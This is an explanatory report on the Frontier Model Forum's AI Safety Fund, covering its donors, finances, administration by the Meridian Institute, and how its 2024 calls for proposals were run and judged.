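# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and research grants pooled by AI companies

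## What the AI Safety Fund is and why four AI companies created it

The AI Safety Fund is just over $10 million set aside for research on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. It pays researchers outside the big AI companies, at universities, research institutes and startups, to develop tests for these models and try them out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build such models, announced the fund on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. By the end of 2025 it had made two rounds of grants, $4 million to 12 recipients and a little over $5.2 million to 11, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

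### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that the same four companies launched on 26 July 2023, three months before the fund. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* page describes it as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the section for trade associations rather than charities. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

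The same page states that the Forum does not lobby. However, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby* (Confino, 2023), a Fortune article from the Forum's early days, described it as a trade organisation that intended to help craft new regulations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five submissions to US consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Whether one calls that lobbying or technical advice, competing companies take common positions through the Forum, and the fund developed within it.

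Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work is separate from grantmaking. It runs working groups on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and what it calls frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will manage the most severe risks from its models. The groups publish short briefs and longer technical reports. In March 2025 the member firms also signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and abilities that could do large-scale harm. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, so a $10 million fund was a big undertaking for it.

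The idea behind the fund was already there in July 2023. In the founding statement, which Google published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies put safety research first among four aims, and said that the research should "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". The fund's own statement of purpose later took over that phrase almost word for word. (The fourth aim, to help develop AI applications against problems like climate change and cancer, is no longer among the Forum's mandates.)

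### The vocabulary of testing

A few terms come up everywhere in the fund's papers, and they are less forbidding than they sound.

A *frontier model* is, roughly, one of the best general-purpose AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's founders first defined it as a model that exceeds the most advanced existing ones, which taken literally would exclude almost every model at any given time. The Forum now uses a looser definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify even if a more recent one is better.

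A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from December 2024, distinguishes two kinds. One measures the most a model could do before the developer adds guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). The other measures what a user can still get out of the model once the guardrails are on. The two can give different results for the same model, and both are useful for safety work.

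A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It works like a school exam, where every pupil gets the same paper and marking scheme, so teachers can compare pupils with each other and this year's class with last year's.

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weak points before somebody else does. It may find weaknesses that nobody had thought of and that a test with fixed questions would miss, but a single exercise doesn't produce a score for comparing one model with another, so both methods are necessary. According to the Forum, red-teaming identifies risks, and more systematic measurement then establishes how common they are and how well the fixes work. In *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (Bajema, 2024), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said that red-teaming is a good starting point but far from "a panacea", and that the Forum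 had therefore supported other methods too.

An *uplift study* tests how much better people do a task when they have a model to help them. Suppose 50 amateur cooks get a difficult recipe and a cookbook, and another 50 get the same recipe and a chef on the telephone. If 10 of the first group and 25 of the second produce an edible dish, the chef's help led to 15 more successes. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group gets a frontier model, a control group gets only web search, and both try to complete steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The gap between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds to what is already on the internet. A benchmark can't measure this, because a model may answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

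### The announcement of October 2023

In a joint statement, which appears on OpenAI's site as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies named Meserole the Forum's first executive director and announced a new AI Safety Fund. Meserole had until then directed the initiative on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The four companies committed "over $10 million" to the fund jointly with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype).

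Not all of the announced $10 million was certain. In a footnote, the companies explained that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money. They also described the $10 million as initial funding and expected more from other partners. The Forum's own version of the statement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, omits both the footnote and the expectation of more funding. The Forum's later lists of supporters include the Packard Foundation, so it seems to have contributed. They include no new funders, although the Forum's annual report of December 2025 puts the initiative at $12 million. The size of each contribution is not public. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, was to administer the money.

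The companies wrote that industry had driven large advances in what AI could do over the past year, and that as these advances sped up, "new academic research into AI safety is required". They created the fund to "address this gap". They gave no figures for the gap and did not explain why it had opened. The claim is still plausible, and it is unusual for an industry to say that the people building its technology are moving faster than the people able to check it.

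The fund's scope was narrower than that diagnosis. In July the founders had listed a wide range of open research questions for the Forum, including how to make models hard to trick, how to read what goes on inside them, and how to supervise them at scale. The fund's primary focus was new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". Measuring a danger is only one part of safety research, but a fund of this size could hardly have covered the rest. The choice also suited the donors, who had just promised the US government that they would do a great deal of testing.

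### The link to the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. In the October announcement, the Forum's founders said they had promised there to "facilitate third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities" in their models, and called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment".

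The quotation is accurate but incomplete. The White House's fact sheet from that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), uses nearly the same words, and adds that some problems may persist after release and that a robust reporting mechanism lets people find and fix them quickly. The full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is more specific. Under the fourth commitment, the companies agree to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, but the commitment does not list research grants.

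A bounty program gives people somewhere to report flaws and pays them for flaws they have already found, whereas a grant pays for a project in advance, whether or not it finds anything, and creates no channel for reports. The October announcement mentioned a disclosure process that the Forum was developing, but this was for AI laboratories to share findings with each other. A company that only gave money to the fund would not have met the fourth commitment as written. The founders claimed only that the fund was part of meeting that commitment, and it is at best a supplement to what they had promised.

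It sits much better with the first commitment, which the announcement does not cite. There the companies agreed to red-team their models with the help of independent experts, and accepted that safety evaluation was "an open area of scientific inquiry" which they would help to advance. They also undertook to support research on AI safety more generally. Paying outsiders to invent better tests is a direct way to do that. (The Forum itself answers to the second commitment, to "establish or join a forum" for shared standards; the four companies announced theirs five days later.)

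The White House commitments were not enforceable. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The fund did not settle this either, because its grants are for research.

### What outsiders can add

The companies have large safety teams and know their own models best, but they chose to fund outside researchers as well. In 2023 the founders explained briefly that these researchers would bring "a wider range of voices and perspectives", and that their work would show industry, governments and civil society what controls they needed. The word "standardized" in the Forum's founding aims suggests a more concrete reason. If each company tests its own model with its own questions, nobody can compare the results, whereas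 an outside group can run the same test on all the models.

The Frontier Model Forum set out the case more fully in an August 2025 technical report on third-party assessments. It wrote that outside assessment may build confidence in a company's safety claims, add independent methods, and supplement the company's expertise. No company can provide the first benefit for itself, however good its staff, because it has an interest in the result. It can provide the other two only in part. A company can hire virologists, but it will not have every specialist it needs, and a team that designed a safeguard is likely to test it against the attacks it had in mind when designing it.

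How much of this a grant can deliver depends on the researcher's access to the model. From the start, the fund has paid only for work on models already released to users, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). A researcher with ordinary access can test such a model only with its guardrails on, and only after the company has decided to release it. That is enough to find holes in the safeguards, but it makes it hard to measure the most the model could do or to check what the company concluded before launch. A grantee can still influence that earlier stage by building a test that the companies run themselves, but then each company is again examining its own model.

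The problem extends beyond this fund. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

### Timeline

In October 2023, the companies expected to issue a call for proposals within a few months and to make grants shortly afterwards. The first grants came about half a year later, but they went to researchers the fund had invited. Counting from October 2023, the fund took over a year to issue open calls and two years to award grants through them.

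- **21 July 2023.** Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **26 July 2023.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- **25 October 2023.** The four companies announce the AI Safety Fund and Meserole's appointment.
- **1 April 2024.** The Forum announces the first round of grants.
- **November and December 2024.** The fund opens calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. The last call closes in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.
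- **June 2025.** The Meridian Institute announces that it is winding down, and the Forum begins to manage the fund directly.
- **11 December 2025.** The Forum names 11 new grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It plans to spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects that target urgent bottlenecks.
- **2026.** The Frontier Model Forum lists no further news of the fund among its publications up to the end of July. Its other work goes on: it has released a scheme for rating how dangerous a given method of getting round a model's cyber safeguards is, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, with public comments open until 21 December 2026.

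## Who pays into the fund and who runs it

Eight donors set up the AI Safety Fund: the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic partners. The partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which promotes the use of AI and data for public benefit; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which grew out of the Hewlett-Packard fortune; Eric Schmidt; and Jaan Tallinn. Since April 2024 the Forum has listed Schmidt Sciences, the research charity that Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, in place of Schmidt.

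### What each donor gave

Neither the Forum nor the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund until 2025, has published a breakdown of contributions, but databases and news reports based on tax filings give two of the amounts.

Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, an entry in a commercial database of US non-profits, lists a $1 million grant from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Its stated purpose is "Ai Safety Fund With the Frontier Model Forum". The recipient, Meridian Prime, was the part of Meridian that held the AI Safety Fund's money.

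The other is from the non-profit that controlled OpenAI at the time. According to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a short news summary, the non-profit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, its largest single grant that year. That was roughly an eighth of what the non-profit gave away that year. Kindora, a grant-search service that uses tax filings, also lists an OpenAI grant of about that size to Meridian Prime. OpenAI may have paid more in other years or from the company's own budget.

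The fund had over $10 million from eight donors, so at least one of them must have given more than $1 million.

The Packard Foundation's contribution, which was still only an intention in October 2023, is harder to trace. The foundation's public grants page, *Meridian Institute*, lists 22 grants to Meridian worth $3.3 million in total. None of those from 2020 to 2023 is for AI, and most are for oceans and climate. A contribution to the fund could still have gone to Meridian Prime, which is a separate recipient, so the list doesn't show that Packard didn't contribute.

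The Forum has not said how much Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the McGovern Foundation or Tallinn gave, so readers can't work out how much of the fund is company money and how much is philanthropy. The AI companies may well have paid for most of what people often describe as their fund, but the published figures don't establish that.

### Later members and later money

Amazon and Meta, which joined the Frontier Model Forum later, do not appear to have paid into the fund. The Forum lists only the original eight as supporters in its December 2025 annual report. Both companies do pay membership fees to the Forum, which now manages the fund, so those fees presumably cover some of the staff time.

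The other partners the companies hoped for have not appeared either, but the fund seems to have received more than the announced $10 million. Meridian Prime reported $12.9 million in contributions for its 2024 financial year and none for any earlier year in its final tax return. The return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' filings.

Some of that money may not have been for the fund. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, gave Meridian Prime $1 million for general support, according to Cause IQ. Without that gift, the contributions come to about $11.9 million, close to the $12 million that the Forum now lists as the size of the initiative. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the original donors gave nearly $2 million more in the fund's first year than the announced figure.

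### What Meridian did

The Meridian Institute was an unusual choice for an AI fund. According to the institute's *About Meridian*, five partners founded it in Dillon, Colorado, in 1997 to work on conflicts over land, air and water. It later brought parties together on climate, food, health and technology. The fund needed its experience as a fiscal sponsor, which receives and manages money for projects that have no legal organisation of their own.

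The Forum would have struggled to do the job itself in 2023. According to its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, also on Siviq, its first employee besides Meserole started only in March 2024. The Forum was also a trade association, whereas Meridian Prime was a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors could deduct their gifts and foundations could give to it with fewer formalities.

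In rough outline, the donors paid Meridian Prime directly. The Forum's return for that year lists almost no income besides membership dues, and no grants paid. Meridian Prime held the money for the purpose the donors had set, invited the first researchers, and later published the open calls for proposals. It signed the contracts with grantees, while the Forum publicised the fund and its grants on its own website.

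Meridian Prime was little more than a legal shell, which Meridian had set up in 2022. Until the fund arrived, it filed only the short electronic notice that the US tax authority accepts from very small non-profits. It reported no salaries, so the people who ran the fund presumably worked for the Institute. It also handled some money from outside the fund. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Meridian Prime Inc* records a grant of $211,582 for work on food systems, starting in November 2024.

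The Forum called Meridian the fund's independent administrator, and it was legally independent. Meridian Prime had its own board, whose published list showed eight members and no seats for the companies. But in the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian wrote that it would draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's member companies.

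### The advisory committee

The October 2023 announcement promised Meridian the support of an advisory committee made up of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian knew how to give grants but had no particular knowledge of AI safety, which such a committee could have provided.

The Forum also promised an Advisory Board to guide its own strategy. Meridian seems to have confused the two bodies a day later, when it announced, in nearly the same words the Forum had used about itself, that the fund would establish an Advisory Board.

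There is little documentation of the committee. In the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 notice about the first grants, Meridian mentioned that an Advisory Committee would give guidance on how to share the results. A cybersecurity call that Meridian Prime (2024) issued later that year has a page header left over from a May 2024 draft of terms of reference for what appears to be a technical review. So someone was drafting rules for reviewers between the first grants and the open calls.

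Neither Meridian nor the Frontier Model Forum seems to have published a list of the committee's members, and the Forum mentions only "a rigorous review process" in its December 2025 announcement. The committee may have met and advised as planned, or it may have existed only in a draft.

### Why Meridian closed and how the Forum took over

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced its closure in a notice dated 12 May 2025, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. The notice blamed a shrinking pipeline of projects and a bad funding environment for US non-profits, and Meridian Prime's final return also lists the loss of federal funding as a cause. "We're out of runway", said board chair Kevin Cavanaugh. The Institute laid off most of its staff and looked for other organisations to take on its projects. It had planned to finish by the end of September, but its archived website says it closed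 in July.

None of this had much to do with the AI Safety Fund. Meridian Prime had $10.7 million in cash at the start of its last financial year, but donors had restricted $11.1 million of its $11.2 million in net assets to specific purposes. The Institute could not use that money to rescue itself.

On 11 June 2025, a month after the notice, Meridian Prime transferred $7 million in cash to the Forum, followed by another $554,260 on 12 August. It also sent $413,674 to the Meridian Institute and about $203,000 to EarthShare, an environmental charity. The return on Siviq includes no reasons for these payments and no terms for the Forum's use of the money. It indicates that none of Meridian Prime's directors or officers, who had been legally responsible for the money, would move to the Forum or any other organisation that received the assets.

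A notice on the AI Safety Fund's website explained that the Forum was well suited to run the fund because of its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. Both are advantages for a funder that wants companies to use its results, although the close connection also weakens the fund's claim to independence. The notice did not mention other candidates. Another charity could presumably have taken over the fund, as Meridian intended for the organisations it sponsored.

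The change came in the middle of a grant round. Researchers who had applied by January learned from the notice that the Forum would announce the results. The Forum made the awards in November and announced them in December. It has not said whether Meridian had already picked the winners or whether the Forum assessed the proposals itself.

### Who governs the Forum

The Forum is a Delaware corporation. The companies are its only class of voting members, and each appoints one director. The Forum's first tax return lists four of its five directors as independent, which on that form means roughly that the Forum does not pay them or do business with them. A director can meet that definition without being independent of the companies.

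By the end of 2025 the board had six members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. This is normal for a trade association, where directors speak for their firms, but a body that chooses scientific projects would normally want researchers in senior roles.

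The transfer also changed who has a say in the fund. Amazon and Meta now appoint two of the six directors of the organisation that runs it, though neither company is on the list of supporters. The philanthropic donors, who are on the list, appoint no directors. They may have kept some influence through the terms of their gifts, which the Forum has not published.

Directors must sign the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy every year, and some must also disclose their financial interests and family ties. Rules like these identify directors who own shares in a grantee. The policy summary in the tax return does not cover the more likely conflict, in which a grantee finds something embarrassing about a director's employer.

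### The June 2025 note on AI and biology

Two days after the first transfer, the Forum published *Latest from the FMF*, an update on its grants for AI and biology. It reported that researchers had completed two benchmarks with the fund's support, one on virology and one on bacterial threats.

The note also announced a larger project, an uplift study in a real laboratory. The Forum was funding it with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would use either a leading AI model or only the internet to try to complete a multi-step procedure at biosafety level 2, the level for work with moderately hazardous organisms. An outside board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

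The Forum did not describe this laboratory study as one of the fund's grants. It credited the fund with the benchmarks but named only itself and Sentinel Bio as funders of the study. The annual report likewise separates the fund from the Forum's "direct funding to grantees". The Forum can therefore pay for research through the fund or directly, and the study should not be counted among the fund's grants unless the Forum says otherwise.

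### The ledger

The table shows what is known about the fund's money. The tax return figures cover all of Meridian Prime's work, most but not all of which was for the fund.

| Entry | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Committed in October 2023 | over $10 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Size of the initiative, as of December 2025 | $12 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Contributions to Meridian Prime, 2024 financial year | $12,862,406 | Siviq |
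| First round of grants | $4 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Cash from Meridian Prime to the Forum, June and August 2025 | $7,554,260 | Siviq |
| Second round of grants | over $5.2 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Cost of running the fund | unknown | |
| Left after the second round | unknown, probably less than $2.4 million | Cash transferred minus second round |

The last figure is an estimate. It assumes that all the cash the Forum received belonged to the fund and that the second round came out of it, which leaves just under $2.4 million. The true figure would be lower if the Forum also had to pay late instalments to first-round grantees or charged its own costs to the fund, and higher if the money earned interest or a donor has added to it. Subtracting both rounds from the Forum's $12 million gives a roughly similar $2.8 million before running costs.

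Running costs are difficult to estimate because Meridian Prime's last return is incomplete. It lists zero income and zero spending for the final year, with a note that Meridian had lost key finance staff and access to its accounting system. For the year before, it shows $1.9 million in "other expenses" but no grants, although the first round began in that period. Meridian Prime took in $13.1 million, including interest, and passed on $8.2 million when it closed. The $4.9 million difference would cover the $4 million first round and leave about $0.9 million for administration and other projects.

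In the Forum's annual report, Meserole writes that the Forum allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund, but the two grant rounds in the same report add up to about $9.2 million. He may have been counting administrative costs or money set aside for later projects, or using the fund's publicized total.

The Forum has not said how many narrowly scoped projects it will fund with the remaining money, or whether researchers will be able to apply. In late August 2026, the fund's page showed no awards or calls for proposals since the December 2025 announcement.

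## How projects were invited, judged and contracted

The AI Safety Fund chose its first grantees by invitation and its second group through an open competition. The competition documents explain in detail what applicants had to do but don't say who would judge the applications.

### The invitations of 2024

In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the first grants would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the fund had approached. The grantees would develop new ways of evaluating frontier models, including red-teaming and benchmarks. In the announcement, the Forum did not name them or explain how they had been chosen, though Meridian promised to publish the names on the fund's website in July.

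Invitations made some sense for a new fund. An open competition needs criteria, application forms and reviewers, and Meridian does not seem to have settled its terms for reviewers by then. Few groups could build a good test of a model's knowledge of virology, so an open call might have produced mostly the same winners several months later. But funders tend to invite people they already know, and a researcher who wasn't invited couldn't tell whether the fund had rejected her or didn't know about her.

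The 12 invited grantees shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. Others could use a form to register interest in later rounds. Meridian named three priorities for those rounds: identifying the risks of frontier models, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting safeguards into practice.

### The three open calls

Meridian Prime published two calls for proposals on 18 November 2024 and a third on 16 December. All three list example topics, but applicants could propose other work in the same fields.

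The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity (RFP stands for request for proposals) has six topics. Four are about measuring risk:

- whether models help people evade oversight
- what risks arise when language models work with biodesign tools, which are specialised software for designing biological parts
- how much models could help with misuse as research assistants
- whether they could help somebody acquire pathogens

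The other two are about making models safer. One is unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The other is tamper resistance for open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these models, so a user may be able to remove their safeguards.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity has four topics: realistic evaluations of what AI can do in cyberattacks, uplift studies, tests of threats that target people (such as phishing), and forecasts of AI's effect on cybersecurity. For the uplift studies, Meridian wanted participants representative of the relevant backgrounds and skills, and suggested comparing help from AI with other tools, internet access or coaching by an expert. Expert coaching is a demanding comparison, because a model can be more helpful than a search engine but much less helpful than a good teacher.

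The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents covers five topics: ways to establish an agent's identity, oversight of agents inside organisations, unexpected behaviour, methods of supervision that still work as AI systems become more autonomous, and the authentication of synthetic media. The last is an odd fit, since a watermark on an image has little to do with how an agent behaves. Meridian seems to have grouped synthetic media with agents because both raise the problem of proving where something came from.

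| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | AI agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Closed | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Size of grant | $350,000 to $600,000 | $350,000 to $600,000 | up to $500,000 |
| Planned number of grants | 8 to 10, shared with cybersecurity | 8 to 10, shared with biosecurity | not stated |
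| Longest project | one year | one year | one year |
| What projects had to study | frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools | frontier models and their deployed versions | frontier models and their deployed versions |

University labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply. The upper budget limits were firm, but the $350,000 was only the bottom of the range Meridian planned for. At those sizes, 8 to 10 grants would have cost between $2.8 million and $6 million, excluding the agents call. Meridian said it might fund more projects if the proposals were good enough.

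Fifteen topics is a lot for a fund that could pay for about a dozen projects. A wide call lets reviewers choose the best ideas on any topic, but most topics will get one project or none, so two teams are unlikely to test the same thing and check each other's results.

### Applying from a university

University researchers could have less than the full nine weeks to apply. The University of California, Santa Cruz sent the two November calls to its researchers on 4 December (UCSC, 2024). Meridian had stopped taking questions on 25 November, a week after the calls opened, so anyone who first heard of them from the university could only read the answers due on 9 December to other people's questions.

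Those researchers had under seven weeks left, including the winter holidays. They had to notify the university's foundation office, send it an intake form before the university's own deadlines, and write the proposal. A startup or an independent researcher could skip the first two steps. The agents call was open for 46 days over the same holidays, and Meridian warned applicants that it would be slow to reply.

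All of this is common in grant competitions, but it favoured groups that had a project ready and needed only funding.

### The eight criteria

All three calls had the same eight criteria:

- Impact: whether the results could improve safety measures in practice.
- Feasibility: a timeline with clear milestones, and a plan for likely difficulties.
- Relevance: a direct application to frontier models, with an account of existing research.
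- Peer review: a plan for getting feedback from other researchers and having them validate the findings.
- Technical qualifications: the team's degrees, publications and earlier work on AI safety and the field in question.
- Ethics: safety protocols for the research, including for sensitive data and dangerous discoveries that nobody expected.
- Equity: how the project would advance equity and diversity in the research community.
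- Accessibility: open-source release of the results, or a good reason to restrict them.

The peer review criterion applies to what grantees would do with their own work, not to how the fund reviewed proposals.

Ethics and accessibility can conflict. A benchmark on dangerous biology is most useful if every laboratory can run it, but wider access also makes misuse more likely. Meridian left applicants to argue each case. Such work can be hard to release quickly. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that a finished benchmark on bacterial threats from the first round was still unpublished, pending a review of whether it contained hazardous information.

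Meridian was more flexible about qualifications than many funders. It was open to applicants without a track record if their project was particularly promising and well defined. It advised them to name experienced advisers, so newcomers still needed to know an expert who would agree to be named in the proposal.

None of the criteria is about cost, so they wouldn't favour a $350,000 project over an equally good $600,000 one, even though funding the cheaper project would leave $250,000 for other research. Reviewers may have considered cost anyway. The calls also give no weights for the criteria, so applicants couldn't tell whether a weak answer on equity might cause a strong technical proposal to be rejected.

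### What applicants accepted in advance

Applicants had to read a template of the grant agreement and confirm that they could sign it if they won. They also had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian assured them that criticism of the donors would not rule out a grant.

Settling the contract first can save a lot of time, because universities and funders sometimes negotiate for months over who owns the results and who may publish them. But every careful applicant had to get the template checked, including the roughly nine in ten who received no grant. The fixed terms may also have deterred institutions that could not accept them and had no opportunity to negotiate.

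In this round, the winners may also have wasted some of that effort. Applicants had confirmed they could sign an agreement with Meridian Prime, but the Forum held the money by the time of the awards, so the winners presumably signed with a trade association instead of a charity. Some universities might see that as a different kind of contract even if the wording was the same. The Forum did not say in its announcement whether the terms changed.

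Applicants also had to say whether Meridian could share their proposals with other funders, which it planned to do only for particularly strong ones. This was sensible because most applicants would be rejected, and some might then get money elsewhere without writing another proposal. But sharing also risked spreading unpublished ideas among people the applicants had not chosen. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has reported whether any project got funding this way.

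### The rule on deployed models

Meridian kept the fund's original restriction to deployed models for the cybersecurity and agents calls but softened the wording. It dropped the restriction from the eligibility rules for biosecurity and allowed work on applications and on tools such as biodesign software. This exception was sensible because the risk from a specialised biology tool does not depend on whether an AI company has released its latest chatbot model.

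The rule favours research that needs little more than an ordinary account with an AI company, such as benchmarks, uplift studies and most red-teaming. It excludes tests before a model's release, the only ones that could lead a company to delay that release. The requirement to study frontier models also makes it hard to fund work on small or old models, which scientists often prefer because they are cheap to run and their internals are easy to study.

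Some of Meridian's topics fit the rule badly. A cryptographic identity system for agents is not research on any particular model. Unlearning and tamper resistance require changes to the model, which outsiders can make only if the model is open-weight or the company cooperates. This may be another reason the biosecurity call, which includes unlearning and tamper resistance, has the looser condition.

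There is still a good case for the rule. The calls offered money but did not promise access to unreleased models. If a project depended on that access, the company would decide which researchers got it and could end the project by withdrawing access. A researcher who studies a released model needs much less from the company, though it can still close her account if her tests break its terms of use. Other groups can repeat her work, and if she finds a weakness, a fix protects people who already use the product.

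These arguments suit a funder with no influence over AI companies, but four of this fund's eight donors build frontier models and could have offered grantees early access to them along with the money. They may have had legitimate reasons not to, such as security and trade secrets, but the calls do not include any.

### The one-year limit

A one-year limit suits research on products that change every few months, since a benchmark that takes three years to build may be too easy for the models available when it is finished. Short projects also suit a fund with no promise of further money, because it cannot safely commit to paying salaries in later years.

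A one-year limit wasn't unusual. At about the same time, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a grants programme on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, the programme's 20 projects were to produce results over 12 months. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI security, also funds multi-year projects and may release the money in instalments that depend on progress, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Paying in instalments gives a funder most of the protection of a short grant without limiting every project to a year.

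The one-year limit disadvantages slow work. A doctoral student needs several years of support, so a one-year grant can hire somebody who is already trained but can't do much to train new people, although the fund's stated mission was to expand the field. Some of Meridian's research topics also take longer than a year. It asked for accurate methods of forecasting AI's effect on cybersecurity, and a forecast for the next three years takes three years to check. It also asked for ways to evaluate whether an agent's behaviour stays stable over time. A team could build either method in a year, but would need more time and other funding to find out whether it worked.

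The limit also gives existing teams an advantage, because a new group can spend months of its year hiring. At least two of the 11 winners, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had built benchmarks with earlier support from the fund. Both had staff in place and a finished project to cite, though they may simply have had the best proposals.

### Who reviewed the proposals

The reviewers' names are not public. The calls refer to "our grant evaluators" without giving their number, their employers or how they would combine their scores. No public record shows whether the planned advisory committee, with its experts from AI companies, read any of these proposals.

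Funders often keep individual reviewers anonymous so that reviewers can be frank. Funders can still describe the review process, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its programme. It received over 300 applications, which more than 150 external reviewers narrowed to 82. An expert panel then assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute made the final selection. The institute named the panel's chair, Siân John of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, and the two public research funders that ran the evaluation.

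The institute's announcement doesn't name the other reviewers, but rejected applicants can see how many stages there were and who was responsible for the decision. The Forum could publish the same details about its own round without identifying anyone. It has a stronger reason to do so than a government body, because the companies on its board make the models that the winners will test.

### The odds and the size of the awards

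According to the Frontier Model Forum, the 11 projects were chosen from over 100 "competitive" proposals, a success rate of at most about 11%. If the Forum left weak or ineligible proposals out of its count, the true rate was lower. On these figures, the odds were no worse than in the UK programme, where 20 of more than 300 applicants won, or less than 7%.

The announcement gives a total of more than $5 million, an average of at least $455,000 per grant. Using the $5.2 million in the Forum's annual report, the average is about $473,000, which is close to the middle of the range for the November calls and about 40% more than in the invited round. These are large grants for a single year. The UK programme paid up to £200,000 per project, and the Foresight Institute typically gives between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. Larger grants can pay for expensive work such as uplift studies with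 many participants, but they fund fewer projects, and the same money would have supported 26 projects at $200,000 each.

The Forum has not published the number of proposals or awards for each call. At least three of the winning projects seem to belong to the agents call, judging by their titles. That would leave at most eight for biosecurity and cybersecurity combined, and eight is the bottom of Meridian's target range. No title mentions watermarks or other ways of authenticating synthetic media, so that topic seems to have received no grant.

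### The wait for a decision

None of the calls gave a date for decisions. The Forum announced the winners on 11 December 2025, 325 days after the biosecurity and cybersecurity deadline and 314 days after the agents deadline. It made the awards in November, so the winners may have heard a few weeks before the announcement, but their wait was still almost as long as the time the fund gave them for the research.

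Other funders were faster, or at least planned to be. The Foresight Institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. The UK AI Security Institute aimed to tell applicants to its Alignment Project the outcome within three to five weeks of their full application, though they had already been through a first stage by then. Funders sometimes miss such targets, so the UK institute's resilience programme is a better comparison because its actual timing is known. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, and the institute had named the winners by late April 2025. It took at most five months to handle about three times as many proposals.

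Meridian's closure probably explains much of the difference but can't easily explain all of it, because Meridian gave notice only on 12 May 2025, 16 weeks after the first deadline. Its finances may have been slowing the process before then. The Forum received most of the money in June and took about another five months to make the awards.

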